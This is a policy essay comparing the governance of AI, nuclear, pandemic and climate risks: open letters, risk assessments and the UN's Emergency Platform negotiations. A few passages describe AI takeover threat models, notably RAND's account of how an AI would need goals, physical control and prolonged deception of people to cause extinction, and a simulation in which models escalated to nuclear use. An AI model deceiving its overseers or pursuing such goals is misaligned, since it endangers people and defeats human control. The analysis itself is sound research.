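# Should AI, nuclear, pandemic and climate risks be governed under one common framework?

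## The Elders' letter and what a common framework could mean

Climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) could each cause worldwide harm, and so far states have dealt with them separately. They agreed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and a framework convention on climate change in 1992. Their common rules on infectious disease are older than either, and they have no worldwide treaty on AI. Political scientists use "regime" to mean the treaties, agencies, rules and habits by which states govern one issue.

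Some scientists, campaigners and former heads of government think this division of labour is failing and want leaders to treat the four dangers together. Many specialists would rather have a good regime for each, since inspecting a uranium plant and financing solar farms are different jobs. Much of the disagreement depends on what states would share, which could range from attention to a treaty.

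An existential risk is, strictly, a risk of human extinction, though many writers also count a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm severe enough to set back civilisation worldwide, whether or not it threatens extinction.

### The letter of February 2024

On 15 February 2024, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking world leaders to act on all four dangers. Nelson Mandela founded The Elders in 2007 as a group of independent senior figures, most of them former presidents, prime ministers or UN officials. The group's *Who we are* traces the idea to a conversation between the entrepreneur Richard Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel. The group has no formal powers. Its members talk privately with leaders and campaign in public. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired the group when the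 letter came out.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a campaigning and grant-making body that works on powerful technologies. FLI's *Our mission* puts advanced AI, military AI and nuclear war first, and lists climate change and biological risks as further interests. In March 2023, FLI asked laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

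The partnership filled a gap for The Elders, whose strategy for 2023–2027 included no programme on AI. The strategy referred to "interconnected existential threats", by which The Elders meant climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Each of these had its own programme, as did armed conflict. The letter repeats whole phrases from the strategy, including a reference to the pandemic that "killed millions and cost trillions", and adds AI to the list of threats.

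The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* argues that humanity already has the knowledge and resources it needs, but that leaders who prefer short-term fixes lack "the political will or capability to take decisive action". It says that only "some of these threats" endanger life on earth itself, and concedes that nobody yet knows how significant the risks from AI will be. The letter therefore uses "existential threat" in its broad sense, and fairly loosely.

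The claim about knowledge is hard to reconcile with a 2023 statement in which The Elders noted with alarm that heads of AI companies admitted to building systems that no one fully understands. If part of the obstacle is scientific, more courageous leaders alone will not remove it. The claim is much easier to defend for clean energy.

The remedy is "long-view leadership", which the letter breaks down into five principles. Leaders should:

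1. think past the next election and deliver for people alive now and for later generations;
2. accept that lasting answers take compromise and collaboration;
3. show compassion for everyone, and design policies that respect equal dignity and rights;
4. uphold international law, and accept that durable agreements need transparency and accountability;
5. offer hope in a shared future instead of playing on old divisions.

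Most of these could apply unchanged to pension reform. Only the fourth offers much guidance on how states should govern a dangerous technology, and it sets a general standard for agreements without proposing a specific agreement.

The letter makes its concrete requests in a single sentence near the end, asking governments to agree how to pay for the move to clean energy, restart arms control talks to cut the risk of nuclear war, conclude an equitable pandemic treaty, and begin to build global governance for AI. These four policies belong to different negotiators. Finance ministries and the yearly climate conferences deal with energy finance, while arms control depends first on the states that own the weapons. Governments were already negotiating a pandemic treaty in Geneva, but AI had no settled forum. The letter proposes no agency, treaty, fund or emergency procedure to cover all four risks.

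The campaign that followed kept to the same plan. The films in The Elders' *Long-view leadership* covered each threat in a separate segment with its own experts. Speakers at a public event in New York that September connected the threats, but in pairs. The Elders' *Long-View Leadership for Long-Term Threats* (2024), the group's review of its year, records that Max Tegmark, FLI's president, concentrated on nuclear weapons and AI, while two of The Elders spoke about the links between climate change and pandemics.

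The organisers timed the letter carefully. Duncan noted in *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* that it came just before the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of ministers and military leaders. Half the world's adults faced elections that year. The letter looks ahead to the UN Summit of the Future in September 2024, where governments were to discuss how to repair international cooperation.

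The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?* reports that over 150 people from nearly 60 countries signed the letter at the start. The signatories listed with the letter (The Elders, 2024) include people who had run parts of the existing regimes. Christiana Figueres had led the UN's climate negotiations, and Mohamed ElBaradei had led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Joy Phumaphi co-chaired a board that monitors the world's readiness for pandemics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, also signed.

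The Elders had counted nearly 4,000 signatures on their letter by the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's letters that dealt only with AI drew far more. The institute lists 31,810 signatures for its 2023 call for a pause and 134,015 for a September 2025 statement on superintelligence. These totals reflect publicity as much as conviction, but they don't suggest that covering four threats in one letter widens its audience.

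### The statement that left out climate change

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had made a narrower comparison on 30 May 2023. In a one-sentence statement, it urged the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement describes only AI as an existential risk in the strict sense, and does not claim that a pandemic or a nuclear war would end the species.

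The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also had a different purpose from the later letter. It says that experts found it difficult to voice their worst fears about AI, and that a short text would show them how many others shared those fears. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war to indicate how serious the risk from AI is, and the signatories ask for no new policy on either.

The 2023 statement on AI extinction risk does not mention climate change. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists climate scientists among the signatories but does not explain the omission. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, did not compare AI to climate change either. He wanted conversations like those nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb, and he pointed to COVID-19 as a danger the public had overlooked until it arrived.

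Readers debated the omission of climate in comments on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on an online forum for effective altruists. One was surprised by it, saying that climate is the major risk the world handles comparatively well and that giving AI only as much attention as pandemics and nuclear weapons get would be promising rather little. Another defended the omission, arguing that AI, like nuclear and biological risk, involves far fewer actors than climate change, plays a smaller part in daily life, and could turn into disaster abruptly. The point about daily life, which the reader qualified with "at least for now", has held up least well. Commenters also raised the tactical concern that in the United States a comparison with climate might anger both the left, who would take it as indifference to climate, and the right, who would take it as proof that AI risk is equally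 political. None of these commenters spoke for the Center, so these are only possible reasons, and it is unclear which of them, if any, influenced its decision.

Critics in the press objected to the comparison itself. One critic in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* complained that the statement put AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics", although it never mentions climate. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported critics' complaint that AI's use of resources feeds the climate crisis.

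The American public brought up climate too. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of people agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up survey, its researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more (43% of younger dissenters and 28% of older ones), and climate change came up particularly often. The researchers warned that comparisons with other threats might provoke a backlash, but they could not tell whether the comparison had made anyone less worried about AI in absolute terms. This is awkward for a campaign that wants leaders to consider four risks together, because some people who see a list of dangers start ranking them.

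### What the two organisations have said since

In their 2023 statement, before the joint letter, The Elders asked for a treaty to create an international AI safety agency, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, because no existing body had "the mandate and expertise" for the job. They did not want an equivalent for the four risks together. The letter's request for "a start" on AI governance is milder.

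Since then, both organisations have written mostly about AI alone. After the Summit of the Future, The Elders (2024) backed the AI provisions of the Global Digital Compact, one of the summit's agreements, especially its plans for an international scientific panel and a global dialogue. The Elders' *Learning from History, Leading for the Future* (2026) records that in October 2025 their board added AI as a fifth programme, alongside climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and conflict. The group now has a separate programme for each risk, much as governments handle each risk under a separate regime, where one exists.

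In March 2026, five of The Elders joined Bengio and other researchers in signing a call to action, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (The Elders, 2026). It presents other global risks as things that AI could make worse. The signatories warn of biological, chemical and nuclear dangers from military AI, and of data centres that use more electricity than entire countries.

In July 2026, Santos, who had succeeded Robinson as chair, and his fellow Elder Denis Mukwege signed a declaration by Nobel laureates at the Vatican. It was the closest thing to a follow-up to the letter, and the Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) reproduces the text. The declaration covers two of the four risks, AI and nuclear weapons, and focuses on where they overlap. The laureates call for a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command and launch systems. They also acknowledge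 "numerous connected threats" and propose a shared pool of data on nuclear weapons, ungoverned AI and other existential threats.

On 21 September 2026 The Elders issued principles on AI for leaders and asked the United States and China to open negotiations on common safety standards. The Elders cited the limits on nuclear weapons, the ban on chemical weapons and the repair of the ozone layer as proof that leaders can do difficult things. States achieved each of these through agreements that dealt only with that problem.

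*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) is FLI's response to the same week's UN meetings, during which President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In it, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, called for national laws in every country to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm and halt the most dangerous lines of development. FLI now calls itself an AI think tank, and the Future of Life Institute's *About us* lists AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology as the technologies. FLI and The Elders still work together. That September they joined six governments and others in co-sponsoring a forum in New York about a treaty on autonomous weapons.

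### Four senses of a common framework

People who call for a common framework can mean at least four things, and these make very different demands on states.

The weakest sense of a common framework is a *shared priority*, in which leaders give the risks joint attention but govern each one separately. In *joint assessment*, one body or process assesses all the risks on a common scale, so that a government could compare the likelihood and harm of an engineered pandemic with those of a nuclear exchange. In a *joint response*, governments use the same emergency procedures, leadership and plans for food, power and communications whatever caused the catastrophe. The strongest sense is a *single regime*, in which one treaty or agency makes and enforces rules for all the risks. Enforcement usually requires verification, which means checking by inspection or measurement that parties keep an agreement,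 but being able to count warheads does not qualify an inspector to audit an AI laboratory.

A government need not adopt these in order. It could have one emergency plan for every disaster without a common scale for comparing disasters. A good argument for such a plan would lend little support to a joint treaty.

The 2024 letter calls for treating the four risks as a shared priority, and the Center for AI Safety's sentence does the same for three risks. The letter appeals to scientific evidence but names no one to assess the risks jointly. The laureates' data pool comes closer to joint assessment. The AI agency that The Elders proposed in 2023 would be a separate regime for one risk. None of these texts calls for a single regime over all four, and signatories such as ElBaradei and Figueres, who had spent years inside one regime, could support the letter without giving up anything specialists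 defend.

Any stronger scheme would have to build on the arrangements that states already have, or work around them.

| Risk | Main existing treaty or body |
|---|---|
| Climate change | The Paris Agreement of 2015, under the UN climate convention |
| Pandemics | The International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization |
| Nuclear weapons | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections by the IAEA |
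| AI | No worldwide treaty; a UN scientific panel assesses the evidence |

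## How the four risks compare and how they affect one another

Governments have limited money to spend on disasters that may never happen. Scholars of existential risk usually argue for dividing it by a portfolio approach, which compares the available measures across all the risks and funds those that reduce the total risk most for the money. One risk may then take most of the budget and another may get nothing.

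Suppose, for illustration, that three independent risks have a 1%, 2% and 3% chance of ending civilisation this century. The chance of escaping all three is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 94.1%, so the total risk is 5.9%. A government can afford only one of three equally priced measures. A shared measure, perhaps bigger emergency food stocks, would cut every risk by a tenth and reduce the total by 0.58 percentage points. Halving the 1% risk would reduce the total by 0.48 points, and halving the 3% risk would reduce it by 1.46.

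So the shared measure is more effective than a specialised one aimed at the smallest risk, but much less effective than one aimed at the largest. To match the latter, it would have to cut all three risks by about a quarter. This argument supports joint assessment, because nobody can pick the best measure without comparing the risks. It does not by itself support shared measures, let alone a single regime. It also requires defensible probabilities and, in this simple form, risks that do not affect one another, and real governments have neither.

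### RAND's comparison of six hazards

RAND, an American research organisation, made an official comparison for the US Department of Homeland Security, which needed one under a 2022 law. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, searched research databases for unclassified studies of six hazards and summarised what was known about each. They did not build a common model or reduce the hazards to a single score. Their ratings look like this:

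| Hazard | Worst consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could destabilise societies or disempower humanity | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Billions of indirect deaths; possibly extinction | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
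| Pandemics | Mass death and illness, with social and economic disruption | Natural outbreaks will increase | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and damage to ecosystems | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades |
| Asteroids and comets | Possibly extinction | An object 3 km across about every 10 million years | Geological record and observation |
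| Supervolcanoes | Damage to the environment and ecosystems, then to societies | About every 15,000 years | Clear that they erupt, unclear on global effects |

The evidence is best for the natural hazards, which are the least relevant to The Elders' letter. Estimates for nuclear war range from negligible to 80%, which gives a budget office almost no basis for calculating expected losses. The researchers expected the four human-driven risks to grow over the next decade, though they could not tell by how much for AI.

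Their treatment of climate change attracted the most attention. Following an earlier paper, they set the threshold for global catastrophe at the death of a quarter of humanity, about 2 billion people. They cited a projection of 529,000 climate-related deaths a year by 2050, and a century at that rate would kill about 53 million. They found no published study suggesting that a single event could reach the threshold, and no evidence that it could be reached indirectly, such as through a collapse of world food supplies. They expected catastrophe for some vulnerable communities by 2050, but thought a global one unlikely by then.

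In the same chapter, Willis and colleagues are much less sure about knock-on effects. Drought can lead to migration and conflict, and several disasters at once can exhaust a government that could have handled each alone. They accept that such cascades could pose a global catastrophic or even existential risk, but say that researchers understand the pathways too poorly to estimate the odds. Estimates of the yearly chance of crop failure in major grain regions range from 0.25% to 50%, depending on region and crop.

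Political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. drew the firmer conclusion, in *Global Existential Risks* (2024), that climate change "is not an existential risk" and should not overshadow dangers that are. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that some earlier research understated the case for counting climate change as a global catastrophic risk. RAND's evidence fits a position between the two. No one has demonstrated a way for warming to kill billions of people, but researchers don't understand cascades well enough to rule one out.

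RAND's team also recommended a portfolio, with an argument similar to the scholars'. Civil defence, government capacity and social resilience would help against many, possibly all, of the hazards, while a spacecraft that deflects asteroids is of little use for anything else. But the team's table of possible measures marks response to and recovery from an AI catastrophe as "not applicable", because the researchers could not say what such a catastrophe would look like. This makes it harder to cover AI in a joint response, though less so where AI causes harm through a familiar disaster such as a pandemic or a power failure.

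### The Lancet Commission's seventeen threats

In October 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a much broader comparison. It defined a threat as any large cause of future ill health that policy could reduce, so its list included obesity and poor schooling as well as nuclear war. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the Commission compared a plausible best and a plausible worst future for each threat between 2025 and 2100. It measured the gap between them in disability-adjusted life-years, or years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death.

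*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the Commission gave only two of 17 threats "extinction potential" before 2100: malicious AI, including its use to make biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. Climate change and natural pandemics were among the other 15, each of which had an avoidable burden of more than a billion healthy years, about the burden of two COVID-19 pandemics. Obesity had the largest burden in this second tier, at 23.1 billion. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) puts the difference between high and low emissions at 1.89 billion healthy years, and reports that the Commission sees climate change as a possible extinction risk only after 2100.

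The AI entry includes engineered pandemics made with AI's help, so the pandemic entry covers only natural outbreaks. The AI entry also includes loss of control over AI systems, which can happen without anyone intending harm. The 17 burdens cannot be added together because they overlap, since one person can suffer from air pollution, poverty and high blood pressure.

The Commission had no past extinction to model, so it relied on forecasters for its top tier. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on short-range questions, put the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100 at 0.4% in the Commission's report, while AI specialists put it at 3%. Both figures come from a 2022 tournament, so an October 2026 headline rested on opinions that mostly predate ChatGPT.

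Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that rewarded 169 superforecasters and specialists for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, and the two groups had done about equally well. Both had underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on three tests of language models, specialists had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models reached, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. These underestimates are a reason to put less weight on the 0.4%, although predicting a test score is not the same skill as predicting extinction.

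Extinction ranks below climate change if its probability is 0.4%, but above it at 3%. If extinction cost each of 8 billion people 40 healthy years, a 0.4% chance of it would mean an expected loss of about 1.3 billion healthy years, somewhat below the Commission's figure for climate change. At 3%, the expected loss would be 9.6 billion, five times the climate figure. The comparison is loose because the climate figure is the difference between two futures. Neither extinction estimate counts people not yet born, and existential risk scholars think extinction is bad mostly because all later generations would be lost. Someone who agrees with them will rank AI and nuclear war far above obesity at almost any probability of extinction.

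Cribb reports that the Commission called its own conclusion about the two extinction threats tenuous. The Commission also asked for a permanent monitor to track all the threats and update the estimates, which would fully qualify as joint assessment.

### A clock and a ranking

The best-known joint assessment of these risks is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project, has published it since 1947. A board of experts sets the time after discussing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies such as AI. On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board has no formula for turning events into seconds, and 85 seconds doesn't correspond to any probability.

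Critics therefore call the Doomsday Clock a judgement rather than a measurement. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), pointed out that it stood further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer 2007, partly because the editors had since added climate change to their definition of doomsday. The Bulletin describes the clock as a metaphor and a call to action. As such, it can support a shared priority, but a finance ministry could not use it to choose between vaccine factories and arms inspections.

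Toby Ord is an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. The estimate was one in ten for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord's total includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, though *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and others cite it as a risk of extinction.

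Estimates of catastrophic risk are easy to criticize. *The Economics of p(doom)* collects expert guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe. They range from 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to almost 100% for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5% in March 2026. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the methods of existential risk research were not yet fit for purpose and handled uncertainty badly.

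A second complaint is that rankings leave out indirect harm. A danger that is unlikely to kill everyone directly can still make other catastrophes more likely, as *Assessing Climate Change’s Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* argues climate change does. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the paper relied on the most pessimistic study of species loss. A synthesis of many studies had estimated that climate change would put 5% of species at risk of extinction at 2°C of warming and 16% at 4.3°C.

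Ord answered both complaints. He wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and that he published numbers because words like "unlikely" hide disagreement. If that margin is right, which critics doubt, AI and engineered pandemics could swap places, but both would stay well above nuclear war and climate change, which would each reach three in a thousand at most. Ord also treated dangers such as war between great powers as "risk factors" that raise the total by making other catastrophes more likely. This concedes much of the critics' point about indirect harm and makes a simple ranking a poor guide to spending.

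### How one crisis sets off another

Scholars of "polycrisis" start from these links. In *Global Polycrisis* (2024), Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues define it as crises in several global systems that become entangled and together do more harm than they would separately. They describe three mechanisms. One slow stress, such as warming or inequality, can weaken several systems at once. A crisis in one system can set off a crisis in another. Two crises can also make each other worse, as when hunger causes fighting and the fighting stops the harvest.

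Willis and colleagues give examples of how the risks in the letter can affect one another. Rising temperatures move people and animals into new areas, where diseases can cross between them. A pandemic severe enough to threaten civilisation could raise the chance of conflict and so of nuclear war. Governments that have broken down are worse at cooperating against later threats.

These mechanisms are plausible, but researchers have measured few of them at catastrophic scale. The RAND team described scenarios that it is "possible to conceive" but gave no probabilities. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), used a literature review and a survey to study hazards that could grow into global catastrophes. Such methods can show which links experts take seriously, but not how strong those links are.

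Links between the risks also change the portfolio sum. In the invented example, suppose the 3% risk is an engineered pandemic, the 2% risk is nuclear war, and a third of each exists only because of AI. Rules that removed AI's contribution to both would lower the total by about 1.6 points, a larger reduction than halving the largest risk would bring. Those rules could come from a separate AI regime. If much of the danger depends on one technology, governing that technology well may be worth more than governing all four risks together.

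### AI's effect on biological and nuclear risk

The evidence for such a link is strongest in biology. Scientists now train AI models on biological data, and these dual-use models can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) describes how a model that helps design protective antibodies could also help someone make a virus more dangerous, and how computer predictions increasingly replace slow laboratory work. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) adds that rapid advances in AI and synthetic biology lower the barriers for malicious users and create weaknesses that current governance does not cover.

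General chatbots know a lot of virology too. Götting and colleagues, in *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), found that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical laboratory questions in the experts' own specialities. However, laboratory work takes more than knowing the answers. In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence, so the models made no clear difference, although the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but developers have since released much stronger ones, and the trial provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a current model.

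AI affects nuclear risk more by influencing decisions than by supplying know-how. Willis and colleagues warn that overreliance on AI could escalate a conflict. Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) announces a joint report that treats AI in military decision-making as a global threat alongside weapons of mass destruction and climate change. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had leading models play the heads of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. No lives were at stake, and the models may well have detected that the crises were simulated, but the result is still a fair warning to any general staff that might consult a chatbot in a crisis.

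AI can also lower other risks. The RAND researchers list faster vaccine development, better monitoring of asteroids and new ways to deal with climate change. An assessment that counted only the danger AI adds would overstate the case for restricting it.

In 2025 RAND returned to the subject with the narrower question of whether AI could cause human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They doubted that even a full nuclear exchange would kill everyone, because people are too numerous and widely spread. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 survivors, whom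 an AI would have to find. Deliberate heating, through mass production of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could in principle leave nowhere habitable.

They could not rule out extinction by disease or by heating, but they thought either would be immensely difficult to bring about. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control physical systems, deceive people for long enough and keep running without human maintenance. Their doubt that nuclear war could cause extinction is in tension with the Lancet Commission, which places nuclear war in its top tier, and even with the previous year's RAND report, which allowed that ecological damage from a nuclear war could end in extinction. In all three scenarios, the AI kills by means that other regimes already cover, at least in part. Laboratory security, limits on warheads and controls on industrial gases would make its task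 harder even without rules about AI.

### What the public thinks

Pollsters seldom ask about all four risks together. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether each of five dangers was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. In the median country, about two thirds called climate change a major threat, and about six in ten said the same of infectious diseases. The list included terrorism and false information online but neither AI nor nuclear weapons.

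Rethink Priorities included all four risks in an April 2023 survey of about 2,400 American adults, which asked what was most likely to cause human extinction. About four in ten chose nuclear war, a quarter chose climate change, fewer than one in ten chose a pandemic, and only about 4% chose AI. This nearly reverses Ord's order, but respondents could give only one answer, so someone who worried a great deal about AI could still have picked nuclear war. The survey also took place before most people had experience of AI at work. Climate change ranked high both when people were asked about harm to a country and when they were asked about human extinction.

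## What happened when governments tried to manage the risks together

Three attempts to manage several catastrophic risks together are documented well enough to learn from. The UN Secretary-General proposed a common emergency procedure for all states, the US Congress passed a law on global catastrophes, and a British think tank drew up a programme for its own government. All three involved joint assessment, joint response or both, but none called for a single regime. The two national attempts got further than the one involving all 193 UN member states.

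### The UN's Emergency Platform

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, first proposed an Emergency Platform in September 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a large enough crisis, whatever its cause, the UN would use it to quickly bring together governments, its own agencies, international lenders, companies and scientists. Guterres's policy brief *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) describes the platform as a set of protocols that would be activated only when needed, with no permanent staff or building.

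The Secretary-General would decide when to activate the platform after consulting the president of the General Assembly, the affected governments, the relevant agencies and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. He would weigh how severe, widespread and complicated the crisis was, and whether an existing body could handle it alone. Agencies would then lend staff from a list drawn up in advance, and this team would write a response strategy. Participating governments and companies would make specific commitments, such as money or a change of policy, and be accountable for keeping them. The platform would close after a fixed period unless the Secretary-General extended it.

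Specialist agencies would keep their roles throughout. In a pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) would still run the medical response, while the platform dealt with problems that no single agency covers, such as debt, food prices and closed borders. The joint response would be fairly limited, since the platform would mostly convene people and put pressure on them.

Guterres defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's people and spreads from one sector to others. He counted two so far this century, COVID-19 and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022. The brief lists seven kinds that might come next:

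- large climatic or environmental events;
- pandemics;
- accidents or attacks involving a biological agent;
- breaks in the global flow of goods, people or money;
- destruction or disruption in cyberspace;
- a major event in outer space;
- unforeseen "black swan" events.

Neither nuclear war nor AI is on the list. An AI disaster might qualify as a cyberspace event, but a nuclear war could qualify only under the last category, which suits it poorly because people have foreseen the danger since 1945. The procedure was also for sudden events, so it would apply to a failed harvest but not to the slow warming that caused it. Of the four risks in The Elders' letter, the platform clearly covered pandemics and part of climate change.

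### Objections from states, and the replies

Most governments liked the idea in principle, according to *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024), a brief for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Western and northern European states were its most vocal supporters. China and the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, were its strongest critics, though none of them seems to have dismissed it entirely.

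Several developing countries insisted that the UN must not use an emergency to interfere in their internal affairs. Hoffman also expected critics to argue that a crisis would count as "global" only if it hurt rich states, which the debt crises of poor countries rarely do. Some wanted numerical triggers so that nobody could activate the platform selectively. Guterres preferred judgement because he thought the numbers could mislead, and his brief promised full respect for sovereignty. That promise addresses the fear of intervention better than the fear of selectivity, since a Secretary-General with wide discretion could still overlook a crisis that mattered mainly to the poor.

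Other critics thought the platform was redundant because UN agencies already coordinate emergencies and the Secretary-General can already call people together. Supporters replied that the existing arrangements work sector by sector and often start too late. Both sides could cite the Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, which Guterres set up in 2022. He needed no new authority to create it, and the General Assembly welcomed it a month later. But he had to improvise it, and supporters wanted a procedure ready in advance.

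Some critics also doubted that one instrument could be flexible enough to handle an economic crash, a famine and a disease outbreak, since each calls for different help. In response, the negotiators changed "the Emergency Platform" to "emergency platforms", in lower case, with a new one for each crisis.

The supporters' case was weakest on funding. Guterres proposed to meet the initial costs from existing resources and then ask participants for help. Some G77 countries wanted those who caused a shock, whether through war or carbon emissions, to pay more towards the response, but none of the drafts included such a rule.

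### From a standing authority to "existing authorities"

Governments negotiated the proposal as part of the Pact for the Future, the main agreement of the September 2024 summit that The Elders had in mind when they wrote their letter. The Secretary-General's role shrank during the negotiations.

| Text | What the Secretary-General would do |
|---|---|
| Policy brief, March 2023 | Convene a platform under a standing authority, after consultations |
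| First revision, May 2024 | Convene platforms, and develop protocols for them in consultation with states |
| Second revision, July 2024 | Develop protocols with states, including criteria for starting and ending a platform |
| Adopted Pact, September 2024 | Consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, within existing authorities |

The third revision, dated 27 August, still included emergency platforms, as Hoffman notes, but they had been removed by the time leaders met on 22 September. In early September, Hoffman had predicted that states would agree on some kind of coordination mechanism. Instead, they adopted Action 54 of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*. In it, states recognised the need for a more coherent response to complex global shocks, but asked the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" that do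 not duplicate others' work.

Smaller changes fit the same pattern. In the July draft, the Secretary-General would "coordinate" the whole multilateral system, but in the final text he only promotes its coordination. Negotiators also added that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock, although its effects might spread across sectors. That makes it even harder to count nuclear war as such a shock.

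Even this text met opposition from Russia, which proposed a last-minute amendment. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Russia complained that states had not agreed the Pact by consensus in advance, as they had promised. The Republic of Congo, speaking for the African states, moved to set the amendment aside. The motion passed by 143 votes to seven, according to *Summit of the Future* (2024), a report by IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

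The rest of the Pact is closer to a shared priority. Its 56 actions cover nuclear weapons, climate change and other issues under separate headings. Its annex on AI, the Global Digital Compact, applies only outside the military domain, so it excludes AI in nuclear command.

### What followed from Action 54

Guterres's office set up an internal task team by April 2025. By June, the team had written a short paper that defined terms, mapped the existing emergency mechanisms and suggested how to involve member states. Consultations with member states were due in the last quarter of 2025, according to the United Nations tracking page *Action 54(a)*.

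There has been little sign of a result since. Officials and governments reviewed the Pact in February 2026 and again in July. IISD's account of the February briefing describes a new public dashboard for tracking the UN's own tasks but mentions no decision on global shocks. Its report on the July meeting covers finance, AI and future generations, but not Action 54. Heads of government will review the whole Pact in 2028.

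The Stimson Center tracks Action 54 through funding because there is no institution to track. In *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026*, Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues (2026) found that humanitarian funding had fallen by about a quarter in a year, to $27.60 billion in 2025, when the stated need was $45.48 billion. Grants from the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, had risen from $547 million to $885 million. These figures give some indication of the resources available in an emergency, but they don't measure whether the UN's procedures have improved. They also make the plan to run a platform on existing resources look less realistic than it did in 2023.

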